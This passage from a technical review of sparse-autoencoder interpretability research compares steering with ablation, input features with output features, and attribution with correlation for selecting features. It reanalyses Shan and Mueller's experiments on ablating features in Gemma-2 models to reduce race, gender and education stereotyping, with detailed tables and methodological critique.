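These averages put token confidence 41%, 37% and 13% ahead of the output score, less than the average improvement of 52.52% that Wang and colleagues report. The comparison may also favour token confidence, because they tried several subsets of features for each SAE, kept the one that steered best, and then gave the output score a subset of the same size. Even so, token confidence did at least as well as the output score, although only the output score uses information about what a feature promotes.

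Liu and colleagues tested the output score on Gemma-2-2B with 500 AxBench pairs and found no benefit. In their own method, a language model reads descriptions of each feature's input and output and judges whether the feature would steer towards the concept. Because a stricter filter keeps fewer pairs, they compared average scores over the whole range of strictness. By that measure, their method beat the output score by 30.5% and no filtering by 23.2%, which implies that the output score did slightly worse than no filtering. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't refute the earlier result, because they used a smaller model, a different judge, different instructions and another rule for choosing the steering strength. Wang and colleagues did see a gain from the output score on Gemma-2-2B, with their own SAEs at a different layer. The output score is thus useful, but its benefit doesn't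 always carry over from one setup to another. Liu and colleagues' descriptions take too much computation to replace it on a large scale. Each feature needs about 760,000 language-model tokens, so a layer of 16,000 features would need about 12 billion.

If output features steer best and correlation finds input features, then features selected by correlation should steer badly, but the evidence is mixed. In the original AxBench results, one method chose the feature whose activations best separated texts with a concept from texts without it, as measured by AUC. It scored 0.186 at layer 20, no better than the 0.191 for the features that came with the benchmark. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also concludes, from several steering methods and tasks, that the features most associated with a behaviour are not the best choice. One reason it gives is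 that SAEs split a concept across several features, and some that steer about equally well fall outside the top ranks.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found instead that features chosen purely for their association with a label often had the matching effect on the output. They matched features to the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by how well a feature's activity on a post predicted the tag. Steering Gemma-2-9B with the 50 best matches did about as well as the published LoRA result on several of the sites. Their full method also discarded features with very low output scores, but leaving out that step made little difference.

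The two results conflict less than they appear to, because AxBench requires a feature for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches and could ignore tags that no feature fitted. They also tuned their method using steering results, though it still worked at a layer they had left out of the tuning. An exceptionally good detector may often steer well too, even if the best available detector of an arbitrary concept does not.

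### Why a good steering feature can be a poor target for ablation

All of these experiments add something to the model, whereas ablation removes something. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes this as the difference between testing sufficiency and testing necessity. Steering tests whether a feature's direction is enough to produce a behaviour in some context. Ablation tests whether the model needs the feature for that behaviour on a given set of prompts, which it may not if another feature can compensate.

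An output feature may be inactive on the prompts that matter. The test for the output score artificially activates the feature, so the "hair" feature can score 0.81 on a prompt unrelated to hair, where ablating it would change nothing. *DSPA* (2026), a method for adjusting a model's answers towards human preferences, deals with this by editing only features that are already active on the current token. It uses the prompt to predict which output features to strengthen or weaken, and in its main experiments it only weakens them. Gradient attribution also avoids the problem, because it gives inactive features a score of zero.

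The edits also differ greatly in size. Suppose the most active feature at a layer has an activation of 40 and the feature of interest has an activation of 5. The output score measures the response to adding 400, while ablation removes 5. We may learn little about the effect of ablation from an edit 80 times as large in the opposite direction. Inferring the effect of a large edit from that of a small one is no safer, since attribution was a poor guide to very strong steering in Guo and colleagues' test.

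Some features matter for a behaviour without pushing the output in any fixed direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. Few features had effects in a consistent direction. The effects were most scattered for features associated with operations such as copying. In the copying task, the prompt repeats a random sequence of words, and the right answer is the word that came next the first time. A feature that helps with copying supports "enlarged" on one prompt and another word on the next. It could be essential to the task and still have an output score near zero, because that score is computed from a fixed set of tokens on an unrelated prompt.

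The opposite risk is that an input feature feeds many later computations, so ablating it disrupts more than the intended behaviour. Suppose an early feature u is active whenever the text describes a woman. A later feature v, computed from u alone, raises the logit of a stereotyped answer, and another later feature, which also depends on u, helps the model resolve the pronoun "she". Ablating v removes only the stereotype, while ablating u also disrupts the model's handling of the pronoun.

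Shan and Mueller predict that ablating the correlation set will have more diffuse effects, on both the biased task and the control tasks, because its features activate on any mention of a demographic group. They expect that ablating the attribution set will mainly lower the probability of the predicted token. This reasoning is plausible, but the input score doesn't measure how many later computations depend on a feature. A feature that detects one rare surname may affect almost no later computation, while a late feature that promotes "she" may affect the output in thousands of unrelated sentences.

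### Injecting and ablating the same features

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) directly compares removing a feature with injecting it. The researchers trained SAEs at two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and looked for features that fire unusually often just before a particular token. They selected the 150 features with the strongest associations at each layer, and 405 of the 600 had enough data to test. For each of these, they removed the feature's contribution and checked whether the model's predictions worsened more for the associated token than for other tokens. They also injected the feature where it was inactive and checked whether the model became better at predicting the associated token.

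| | Injection had the expected effect | Injection did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation had the expected effect | 162 | 21 | 183 |
| Ablation did not | 100 | 122 | 222 |
| Total | 262 | 143 | 405 |

The tests disagreed on 121 features, or 30%. Injection had the expected effect for 89% of the features where ablation did, but ablation had it for only 62% of the features where injection did. Someone who uses steering to choose which features to ablate can therefore expect a substantial share of the ablations to have little effect. One likely reason is redundancy, since injecting a feature where its duplicates are inactive can help even if removing it alone does little.

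Some of the disagreement may come from the tests themselves. To check the ablation test, the researchers ablated directions calculated from the token's gradient, which should certainly affect that token. The test detected 90% of these in the smaller model. In the larger model the check often failed, and at one layer 93% of the ablations hurt other tokens more than the intended one. The ablation test may therefore have missed real effects of some of the 100 features that only the injection test supported. The researchers had not planned the injection test in advance, and it had no control features, so some of its successes may reflect a general disturbance. The ablation test did have control features, with similar activity but different associated tokens. Only 0.5% of these passed, compared with 45% of the selected features.

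### What the four scores measure

| Score | What it measures | Does it use the prompts of interest? | Does it involve an edit? | Score of a feature that is silent on those prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input score | Whether the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens its direction resembles | No | No | Can be high |
| Output score | How likely those tokens become under very strong steering | No | Yes, a large addition | Can be high |
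| Activation correlation | How closely a feature's activation follows a label | Yes | No | Undefined |
| Gradient attribution | The estimated effect of removing a feature's activation on a chosen output | Yes | No, it estimates one from gradients | Zero |

The definitions of correlation and attribution do not guarantee that correlation finds input features or that attribution finds output features. In the example of the stereotyped answer, u is an early detector and v is a late feature that acts on the output. The logit changes by 3 for each unit of v and, through v, by 6 for each unit of u. When u is 1 and v is 2, activation times gradient is 1 × 6 = 6 for u and 2 × 3 = 6 for v. Attribution gives them equal scores because a gradient includes everything that later layers do with a feature. Their correlations with any label are also equal, because v is always twice u. Neither method can therefore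 separate the detector from the feature that acts on its signal.

Shan and Mueller select features layer by layer, which blurs the distinction further. Arad and colleagues found that early layers contain mostly input features and late layers mostly output features. If so, both the attribution set and the correlation set will contain many input features from early layers and many output features from late ones.

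The kind of feature that correlation finds also depends on the label. In one of Shan and Mueller's prompt formats, the label is the model's own prediction. The features in the Pythia experiment were also found through a statistical association, but with the next token, and 45% of them had a specific effect on predicting that token.

Shan and Mueller hypothesise that the top correlated features are sensitive to a demographic group's presence in the input, and that the top attributed features are sensitive to the probability of the predicted token. A direct test would calculate input and output scores for the features in each set. Their experiment on demographic bias instead compares the effects of ablating each set, so it can show that the choice of method matters, but not that the type of feature is the reason.

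## Ablating both kinds of feature to reduce demographic bias

In a paper published at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, Shan and Mueller ask whether a model can stop assigning races and genders to professions while still recognising that Ming is probably an Asian name. They count recognising names as legitimate, because names carry real demographic information, and assigning races and genders to professions as stereotyping. If both depend on the same features, an ablation that removes the stereotypes will also damage name recognition. Shan and Mueller ablate the features found by attribution and those found by correlation separately, and measure stereotyping and name recognition after each ablation.

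### Tasks, prompts and ablations

The main experiments use Gemma-2-9B-IT, the version of Gemma-2-9B that Google trained to follow instructions. Each prompt lists eight names or professions and asks the model to give each one a label. The five tasks are Race–Name, Gender–Name, Race–Profession, Gender–Profession and Education–Profession. The race labels are Black, White, Asian and Hispanic, and the education labels run from high school to doctoral. In label-last prompts the model writes lines such as "Ming -Asian", and in label-first prompts it writes "Asian -Ming".

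The prompts use 400 names, 50 for each combination of race and gender, and 41 professions, such as nurse, sheriff and CEO. Each name appears in four prompts per task and each profession in eight, which makes 523 prompts in all. The score for a profession is based on at most eight answers, so a few changed answers can change the averages.

For each source task, Shan and Mueller take the 100 features per layer with the largest absolute attribution and the 100 with the largest absolute correlation. They set one group to zero at the last token before the dash, then test the model on the source task and on related ones. For example, they select features on Race–Name and check whether ablating them changes the races the model assigns to professions.

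This is a large edit because, according to an appendix, the ablation covers every other layer of the 42-layer model, or about 2,100 features. In most layers, the top 100 features hold 75 to 85% of the total absolute attribution, and another 100 would typically add only 5 to 10%. By the gradient estimate, the attribution set includes most of what the features at those layers contribute to the answer, so ablating it is likely to remove useful information along with any bias.

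### How the bias score works

For names, the score is the percentage of correct labels. Professions have no correct race or gender, so Shan and Mueller use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answers are from a reference distribution:

KL = Σ p(c) × log₂(p(c) / r(c))

Here p(c) is the share of a profession's answers that carry label c, and r(c) is that label's share in the reference. For race and gender, all labels have equal shares in the reference. For education, the reference is the schooling of US workers in that profession, taken from official statistics. The reported score is the average over professions, and lower scores count as less biased.

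The published values imply base-2 logarithms, so the gender score runs from 0 to 1 and the race score from 0 to 2. A profession that the model calls female 90% of the time scores 0.53, and one with a 60/40 split scores 0.03. If all eight answers are the same, the gender score is 1.

Scoring each profession separately matters because the overall totals don't show the skew. Across all professions, the unablated model's label-last answers were fairly evenly split, at 28.0% White, 26.8% Black, 26.5% Hispanic and 18.6% Asian. The average race score was still 0.910, because the model tended to give the same race each time for any one profession.

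Eight random answers usually don't split evenly. A model that chose a gender at random with equal odds for each profession would average about 0.10 on gender, and one that chose race labels at random would average about 0.32. Scores near those values are as low as one could expect from a model whose answers don't depend on the profession.

### Results with the label last

The table gives the results for the attribution and correlation sets. Name accuracy refers to race in the rows for race features and to gender in the rows for gender features. Dashes mark combinations that Shan and Mueller did not report.

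| Features selected on | Set | Name accuracy | Race KL | Gender KL | Education KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | | 94.9% race, 87.3% gender | 0.910 | 0.686 | 1.692 |
| Race–Name | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | – | – |
| Race–Name | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | – | – |
| Race–Profession | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 | – | 2.018 |
| Race–Profession | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 | – | 1.565 |
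| Gender–Name | Attribution | 88.0% | – | 0.644 | – |
| Gender–Name | Correlation | 87.5% | – | 0.656 | – |
| Gender–Profession | Attribution | 87.3% | – | 0.662 | 2.266 |
| Gender–Profession | Correlation | 87.6% | – | 0.690 | 1.650 |
| Education–Profession | Attribution | – | 0.821 | 0.619 | 2.969 |
| Education–Profession | Correlation | – | 0.937 | 0.656 | 1.172 |

Ablating the attribution set selected on names gave the best result for race. It lowered the race score by 34.2% but also lowered name accuracy by two points. If we take 0.32 as the floor for the race score, the ablation removed just over half of the avoidable skew. Ablating the correlation set from the same task left recognition intact but raised the race score by 23.6%.

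The correlation set selected on Race–Profession did worse, cutting name accuracy by almost 14 points and raising the race score by 11.1%. (The main text reports a minimal improvement in bias, but the appendix table shows an increase.) This set had the diffuse effects that Shan and Mueller predicted for correlated features, but the set selected on names did not.

The effect also varied by profession. After the Race–Name attribution ablation, the race score fell by 1.45 for sheriff, 1.27 for engineer, 1.09 for cashier and 0.99 for developer. It rose by 0.16 to 0.36 for janitor, sewer, carpenter and counselor, so the edit increased stereotyping for these professions even though it reduced it on average.

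The gender results are much weaker than the percentages make them look. Ablating the attribution set selected on names lowered the gender score by 6.1%, from 0.686 to 0.644, and name accuracy rose slightly. But the score did not change for most professions. Nearly all of the drop in the average came from cook, which fell by 0.59, and CEO and supervisor, which fell by 0.54 each. When one of eight identical answers changes, a profession's score falls from 1 to 0.46, a drop of 0.54. With seven valid answers, the drop is 0.59. The entire gender improvement therefore appears to come from about three changed answers out of 328.

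Shan and Mueller conclude that gender bias is more separable from the model's other abilities than race bias is. The results give little support for this, because an ablation that changes so few answers would be expected to leave name recognition unaffected. Shan and Mueller also place all the gender ablations in the region where bias falls and accuracy improves, but in their table the gender score rises slightly in three of the eight, including the correlation set selected on Gender–Profession.

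### Prior collapse in the education task

The ranking of the two methods reversed for education. Ablating the attribution set raised the education score by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969, while ablating the correlation set lowered it by 30.7%, to 1.172. Shan and Mueller call the failure of attribution "prior collapse", meaning that without those features the model defaults to a bachelor's degree, whatever the profession.

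The next table shows the professions for which Shan and Mueller give figures. For comparison, the last column uses an official US table of 2009 data, *Educational attainment for workers 25 years and older by detailed occupation*, which is older than the edition they used. Its figures for teachers are for elementary schools.

| Profession | Before ablation | Attribution set ablated | Correlation set ablated | US workers in 2009 |
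|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75% bachelor's, 25% master's | 100% bachelor's | 12% high school, 38% bachelor's, 50% master's | 47% bachelor's, 45% master's |
| Counselor | 25% bachelor's, 75% master's | 86% bachelor's, 14% high school | Not given | 25% bachelor's, 46% master's |
| Lawyer | 100% doctoral | Not given | 29% bachelor's, 29% master's, 43% doctoral | 97% doctoral or professional |

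The counselor figures show a real loss of knowledge. A master's degree is the most common qualification among counselors, but the model stopped giving that answer altogether. The score for counselors, measured against the 2009 data, rose from about 0.5 to about 1.5.

The teacher figures are more ambiguous. The prompt asks for one label, and a bachelor's degree is the most common level among elementary teachers, so answering "bachelor's" every time is sensible. Doing so still raises the score from 0.3 to 1.1, because the score compares the answers with the whole spread of qualifications.

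Shan and Mueller suggest that the model defaults to the education level that was most frequent in its training data. That is possible, but it isn't the level the model gave most often before the ablation, when 40.5% of its answers across all professions were associate degrees and 31.1% were bachelor's degrees.

Correlation ablation did not always move answers towards the truth either. The main text reports that lawyer predictions concentrated more strongly on doctorates, but the appendix reports a fall from 100% to 43% and describes the result as more balanced. Almost every lawyer has a doctoral or professional degree, so 43% is far too low. With the 2009 data, the score for lawyers worsens from 0.05 to about 2, so the overall improvement must have come from other professions.

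A few professions may also dominate the education average. In one education ablation, one profession's score rose by as much as 39.9, though Shan and Mueller don't say which feature set caused it. KL can get that high only if the model gives an answer whose reference share is about one in a trillion, which suggests that the calculation replaced a share of zero with a tiny number. That one case would add 0.97 to the average over 41 professions, which is about three quarters of the attribution set's increase if that set was responsible.

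### When lost information counts as fairness

The different references could explain much of the contrast between education and the other tasks. Suppose an ablation makes the model forget what it knows about professions, and its labels start to depend on the order of the list instead. The race and gender scores would fall towards 0.32 and 0.10, which counts as a reduction in bias. The education score would rise, because the reference for lawyers differs from the reference for janitors and only a model that can tell them apart can match both. The same damage would count as success in one task and failure in the other. (If the model settled on a single race for every profession, the race score would rise too, so losing information does not always look like fairness.)

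Several rows of the results table fit this explanation. The attribution sets selected on Race–Profession and Gender–Profession also made the education answers worse, raising the education score by 19% and 34%. The attribution set selected on education, by contrast, lowered both the race and gender scores by about 10%. It reduced the gender score to 0.619, lower than either attribution set selected on gender did. If gender stereotypes had their own mechanism, we would expect the features selected on gender to lower the gender score more.

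Shan and Mueller interpret the contrast differently, as evidence that each kind of bias has its own mechanism and needs its own method. Their results don't rule this out. Separating the explanations would require scoring education against equal shares as well, or testing whether the model still answers other factual questions about the professions correctly after the race and gender ablations. The attribution set selected on Race–Name, which produced the best race result, has no reported education score.

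The education reference has a further weakness. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measures of education and training* explains that attainment figures record the schooling workers have, which may be more than the job requires. The prompt doesn't specify which of these the model should report, so a model that always correctly gave the required level could still get a poor score.

Equal shares are also an odd target for a model that has to pick one label and always writes its most probable token. To score well on "nurse", it must answer "Male" in about half of the prompts, even though only the surrounding list differs between them. A model that gives the same answer every time gets the worst possible score, and the prompt has no option to decline.

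A cleaner test is to change only a person's race and see whether the model's answer changes. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, ran this test on medical cases. They reject equal rates across groups as a goal in medicine, because a model could meet that goal by ignoring relevant clinical facts that are associated with race.

Ablating a single feature worked well in a simple task, although the researchers had chosen it on correlational evidence, because it was the strongest predictor of patients' race in a probe trained on hospital notes. When they asked Gemma-2-2B to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, ablation reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. For realistic cases, they also ablated other features whose descriptions concerned race, for a total of seven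 in Gemma-2-2B and nine in Gemma-2-9B. This changed the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits by at most 2.9%, and in most tasks it barely changed the effect of swapping the patient's race. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced that effect in four of the five tasks but overcorrected in the fifth.

These results complicate the finding that ablating correlated features makes race bias worse. Ablating a feature chosen for its association with race can reduce a stereotype when the task is simple, but it can have almost no effect when the prompt contains a long clinical note, even if other race features are ablated too. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts in the harder tasks.

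### Damaged output

Ablation can also improve a fairness score by making the model's answers impossible to classify. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, asked two models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counted an answer as unfair if it chose a group. Ablating a set of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the share of unfair answers by 0.127, but Alam rejected the result because 31% of the answers could no longer be classified. Excluding these answers from the score had not prevented the false improvement, since the remaining answers may not be typical.

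Shan and Mueller also discard invalid labels before calculating KL, but they report how often these occur. On label-last prompts, 92.5% of labels were valid after attribution ablations and 95.6% after correlation ablations. The average over the four feature sets selected on Race–Profession was only 73.6%, so the scores for those features warrant more caution.

Ablating the features found by correlation changed the number of usable answers by more than a quarter for 16.1% of professions, compared with 2.0 to 2.4% for those found by attribution. Ablating a correlation set can therefore leave most labels valid overall but remove enough answers from some professions to make their scores unreliable.

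They measured fluency by the output's perplexity under another model, GPT-2 Large. Perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose by 30% on average after attribution ablations and by 4% after correlation ablations. In lists with such a rigid format, a rise usually comes from stray punctuation or irregular spacing, though a different choice of labels could also change perplexity.

The increase in perplexity varied widely between tasks. Ablating the attribution set selected on Gender–Profession raised perplexity by 70.5% and reduced the gender score by 3.5%. (The appendix pairs this increase with a 6.1% reduction, which the results table gives for Gender–Name.) Ablating the attribution set selected on Race–Name raised perplexity by only 3.4%, and 93.4% of labels were valid, so broken output is unlikely to explain the largest fall in race bias.

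### Label-first prompts and a smaller model

The race result did not hold when the prompt format was changed to put the label first. In that format, every race ablation lowered name accuracy and raised the race score. For gender, ablating the attribution and correlation sets still reduced bias but also lowered accuracy. The effect on fluency reversed, with attribution ablations lowering perplexity by 11% on average.

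However, this format had almost no race bias to remove. The baseline score was about 0.30, slightly below the 0.32 that random labels would produce. An ablation could hardly have improved on that, so the increases are weak evidence of whether attribution finds the right features for race. The loss of name accuracy is more informative, since the model started at 88.2%.

The position of the edit also complicates the comparison. In label-last prompts, Shan and Mueller edit the model at the end of the name or profession, just before it generates a label. In label-first prompts, they edit it at the label, which the model has already generated, so the ablation can change the item that follows and the labels on later lines, but not the label at that position. The two formats therefore test different interventions as well as different features.

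Shan and Mueller repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B-IT with the label last. Attribution ablations lowered the gender score by about 24% and left name accuracy about the same or slightly higher. The smaller model's baseline was only 0.115, close to the 0.10 expected from coin tosses, so the reduction was about 0.03, equivalent to very few answers. This is weak evidence that the effect was stronger than in the larger model.

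For race, attribution reduced the score by only 2.5 to 3.9%, although name accuracy rose by 6 to 8%. The correlation set selected on Race–Name again made bias worse, by 8.0%. Every education ablation increased bias, including the one based on correlation, so correlation's advantage on that task did not carry over. Shan and Mueller give these results less weight because the smaller model identified the race of a name correctly only 61.8% of the time. They could not test Llama models the same way because attribution scores from the available SAEs were zero or too small to use.

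### What the selected features respond to

In label-last prompts, the correlation label is the model's own answer rather than a fact about the input. For race labels on names, this makes little difference, because the model's answer matches the name's actual race 94.9% of the time. Professions have no actual race, so for them the method finds features that correlate with the model's answer. These features could detect certain kinds of work or be part of how the model chooses.

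The small number of professions also makes accidental matches likely. Each profession appears eight times, but a feature that fires on "nurse" will tend to do so every time, so the prompts provide closer to 41 independent examples than 328. A trait that a few professions happen to share, such as indoor work in the invented example, can then correlate strongly with a label.

Ablating the correlation set selected on Race–Name did not damage the model's recognition of a name's race. Accuracy rose from 94.9% to 95.2%. The features in this set are closely associated with the names' race, but the model did not need them to recognise it. Even if these features do detect race, the model may have others that carry the same information, or it may determine the race before the token where the ablation takes place.

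The attribution sets also contained few obvious demographic features. Shan and Mueller describe five of the highest-ranked features from the two name tasks, all in layers 29 to 39. One responds to numbers and timeframes, another to dates and numerical values, two to programming syntax, and one to technical terms in scientific writing. They conclude that the model uses signs of formal or technical language as proxies for competence, which it associates with particular demographic groups.

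That explanation goes well beyond the evidence. The prompts are plain lists and contain no formal prose whose style could vary. A feature that responds to programming syntax might instead help the model write lines in a fixed format, which would also explain why perplexity rises after many attribution ablations. Ablating each kind of feature separately, and checking the format as well as the labels, would help decide between the two explanations.

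The descriptions may be unreliable. They come partly from Neuronpedia, a public website that describes features using the text that activates them most strongly. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature labelled there as vehicle maintenance and repairs activated on heart valve replacements in hospital notes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue more generally that such a label can describe when a feature is active without describing its effect on the output.

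### Pronouns in Winogender

Shan and Mueller also tested the ablations on text other than lists. They ablated features selected on Gender–Profession and ran the model on Winogender, a benchmark of 720 sentences in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 "gotcha" sentences, the pronoun's gender conflicts with the occupation's majority gender, so a model that relies on stereotypes will tend to get them wrong.

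| Features ablated | Accuracy on all sentences | Accuracy on gotcha sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.785 | 0.696 |
| Attribution set | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Correlation set | 0.813 | 0.786 |
| Intersection set | 0.811 | 0.783 |
| Difference set | 0.812 | 0.789 |

Ablating the attribution set substantially improved the model's accuracy on the gotcha sentences, where a reduction in stereotyping should appear. The model got about 24 more of them right, while its accuracy on the other 480 sentences stayed close to 83%. Unlike the KL scores, this test has correct answers, so a model can't do well just by giving more even answers.

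Shan and Mueller emphasise that attribution had the largest gain, but its lead over correlation on the gotcha sentences is only 0.01, or two or three sentences out of 240. That is almost no reason to prefer attribution. Ablating the correlation set had slightly raised the gender score on lists of professions, from 0.686 to 0.690, so that score was evidently a poor guide to which ablation would help with pronouns.

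The similarity between the last two rows is even harder to explain by the choice of features. The intersection and difference sets share no features, yet their overall accuracies differ by 0.001. This could happen if the stereotype depends on features from both sets, so that ablating either set disrupts it. The gain could also come from something all the edits share, such as passing the model's activations through the SAEs. Running the model with the SAEs in place and nothing ablated would test the second possibility.

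### The missing random control

Shan and Mueller did not ablate random features for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on Winogender, or of the fall in the race score, depends on the choice of features.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) includes such a control. A steered model corrected itself 3.8% of the time, which fell to 2.8% when the researchers ablated 26 features associated with self-correction. For the control, they ablated three sets of 26 random features that fired about as often and as strongly as the originals. The rate was then 4.2%, slightly above the original 3.8%, so the reduction was not a general effect of ablating active features.

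Alam drew ten random sets of attention heads for each model, matched by layer to the heads under study. In Qwen 2.5 7B, where 76% of answers were unfair before any ablation, ablating the nine usable sets produced rates from 64% to 100%. Comparing against only one random set could therefore make a useless selection method look harmful if that set's rate was 64%, or helpful if it was 100%.

For race, the correlation sets serve as a partial control for the size of the ablation. Like the attribution sets, they contained 100 features per layer, and on average they changed the distribution of labels slightly more (0.100 compared with about 0.091). Yet both correlation sets selected on race raised the race score, while both attribution sets lowered it. The fall in race bias on label-last prompts is therefore not a general effect of large ablations. On Winogender, every set reduced bias by about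 the same amount, so comparing the sets can't rule out a general effect there.

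## The intersection and the difference of the two feature sets

An attribution set can include features that only help the model format its answer, and a correlation set can include detectors that the model doesn't use. To avoid both problems, Shan and Mueller also ablated two combinations. The intersection set contains the features that both methods rank in the top 100 at their layer, and the difference set contains the rest of the attribution set. Ablating the intersection usually had little effect on bias, but in one case nearly doubled it. Ablating the difference usually had about the same effect as ablating the whole attribution set.

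### The case for combining the rankings

Suppose a layer has 16,384 features, 20 of which produce a stereotype, and each method selects 100 features. The attribution set contains 16 of the 20 and the correlation set contains 12. If the two methods make unrelated mistakes, the sets should share about ten of the 20 (16 × 12/20 = 9.6) and on average less than one irrelevant feature (84 × 88/16,364 = 0.45). About 95% of the intersection would then be relevant, compared with 16% of the attribution set, but the intersection would contain only about half of the 20 features.

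Shan and Mueller expected the intersection to represent bias most precisely, though it might miss some features. They expected the difference set, which they call "non-overlap", to have effects like those of the attribution set but weaker, because it keeps only the causal features that correlation did not find.

The prediction for the intersection requires enough features that both follow the demographic and move the answer. Arad and colleagues found very few features with both a high input score and a high output score. Correlation and attribution don't measure the same things as those scores, but the finding is a reason to expect small intersections.

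### Effects on bias and name recognition

The table gives the label-last scores, where lower is better.

| Features selected on | Score | No ablation | Intersection | Difference | Whole attribution set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race–Name | Race | 0.910 | 1.784 | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Race–Profession | Race | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.653 | 0.700 |
| Race–Profession | Education | 1.692 | 1.614 | 2.927 | 2.018 |
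| Gender–Name | Gender | 0.686 | 0.688 | 0.638 | 0.644 |
| Gender–Profession | Gender | 0.686 | 0.693 | 0.663 | 0.662 |
| Gender–Profession | Education | 1.692 | 1.677 | 2.266 | 2.266 |
| Education–Profession | Race | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.823 | 0.821 |
| Education–Profession | Gender | 0.686 | 0.652 | 0.614 | 0.619 |
| Education–Profession | Education | 1.692 | 1.600 | 2.872 | 2.969 |

The intersection sets preserved name recognition, which stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline in every case, and fluency, with perplexity falling by 0.39% on average. But they hardly reduced bias. The largest improvement was about 5%, and the set selected on Race–Name raised the race score by 96%, the worst race result in the label-last experiments. A profession scores 2 if all eight answers give the same race and at most 1.46 if one differs, so an average of 1.784 means that at least 60% of the professions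 got the same race every time.

One possible reason is that features associated with a demographic can work against a stereotype as well as for it. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that a feature that is more active on stereotypes may support a counter-stereotypical answer, so removing it can increase bias. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports ablations that fit this explanation. The researchers zeroed, one at a time, the 100 features most associated with stereotypes in each of three parts of the model (the MLP outputs, the attention heads and the text embeddings). No single ablation lowered the likelihood of a stereotypical sentence by more than 2.38%, and about half of them raised it. Shan and Mueller rank features by absolute value under both methods, so the intersection of their two sets can contain features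 that work for or against a stereotype.

The model might also have chosen the same race for almost every profession, which would give a score near 2 without strengthening any particular stereotype. Counting how often each race appears across all the professions would distinguish the two explanations. The model still identified the race of 95.1% of names, so it could still use all four labels.

Shan and Mueller suggest that the features in the intersection may be especially important to the model's stability. As evidence, they report that after ablating them, 64.5% of the label shares were exactly 0 or 1, the highest rate for any kind of set. That rate is hard to interpret without the rate before ablation. The unablated model averaged 0.686 on gender, which is possible only if at least 42% of professions already received the same gender every time. An ablation that changed nothing would leave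 those shares at 0 or 1.

The other evidence is stronger. Ablating an intersection set changed the number of usable answers by more than a quarter for 21.0% of professions, compared with 16.1% for correlation sets and about 2% for attribution sets. Losing answers also raises the race score by itself, because small samples look more uneven. Randomly assigned race labels would give an average score of 0.32 with eight answers per profession and 0.68 with four. Missing answers can't explain a score of 1.784, but they make it less reliable.

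The prediction for the difference set was half right. The difference set's effects were similar to the attribution set's on eight of the nine scores, but weaker on only four. The two sets also had almost the same side effects, with perplexity rising by 29.2% for the difference set and 30.0% for the attribution set.

Several gaps between the two sets are too small to interpret. The difference set selected on Gender–Name beat the attribution set by 0.006, which can happen if one answer out of 328 changes. The set selected on Race–Profession did better on race by 0.047, which could come from three or four answers. It also raised the education score much more than the attribution set did, to 2.927 versus 2.018, so it can't be called better overall.

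### Why the separate effects do not add up

The intersection and difference sets have no features in common and together make up the attribution set. If their effects on the race score were additive, we could predict the result of ablating the whole attribution set. For Race–Name, the intersection changed the score by 1.784 − 0.910 = +0.874 and the difference changed it by 0.615 − 0.910 = −0.295. The prediction is

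0.910 + 0.874 − 0.295 = 1.489

The observed score was 0.599. The same calculation comes within 0.05 of the observed value for six of the other eight scores, mainly because the intersection had little effect in those cases. For the education score after the Race–Profession ablations, it predicts 2.849, but the observed value was 2.018.

The Race–Name result shows that the effect of ablating the intersection depends on whether the difference set has also been ablated. Ablating the intersection raised the race score by 0.874 in the intact model, but lowered it slightly, from 0.615 to 0.599, when the difference set had already been ablated. We therefore can't describe the features in the intersection simply as causing bias or preventing it.

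But the score itself isn't additive, so the failure to add up doesn't prove that the features interact inside the model. Suppose a profession appears in eight prompts, and the model answers "Male" whenever that label has the higher logit. Ablating the intersection set raises the label's lead by 1 on every prompt, ablating the difference set lowers it by 4, and ablating both lowers it by 3, which is the sum of the separate effects.

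| Ablated | Lead of "Male" on the eight prompts | Answers | Gender score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5, −0.5, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 male, 2 female | 0.19 |
| Intersection | 0.5, 0.5, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 8 male | 1.00 |
| Difference | −4.5, −4.5, −2, −2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 male, 4 female | 0.00 |
| Both | −3.5, −3.5, −1, −1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 male, 4 female | 0.00 |

The effects on the logits add exactly, but adding the changes in the score predicts 0.81 for the joint ablation, when the actual value is 0. As with Race–Name, ablating one set sharply raises the score, ablating the other lowers it, and ablating both gives about the same result as ablating the second set alone.

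Even with smoother measures, the effects of separate parts may not sum to the effect of the whole. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that splits the contribution of each of 50 features into two perpendicular parts, and compares removing each part with removing the whole feature. The parts' separate effects on the model's prediction loss summed to 12% less than the effect of the whole features in Llama 3.1 8B, and to 9% more in Pythia-1.4B.

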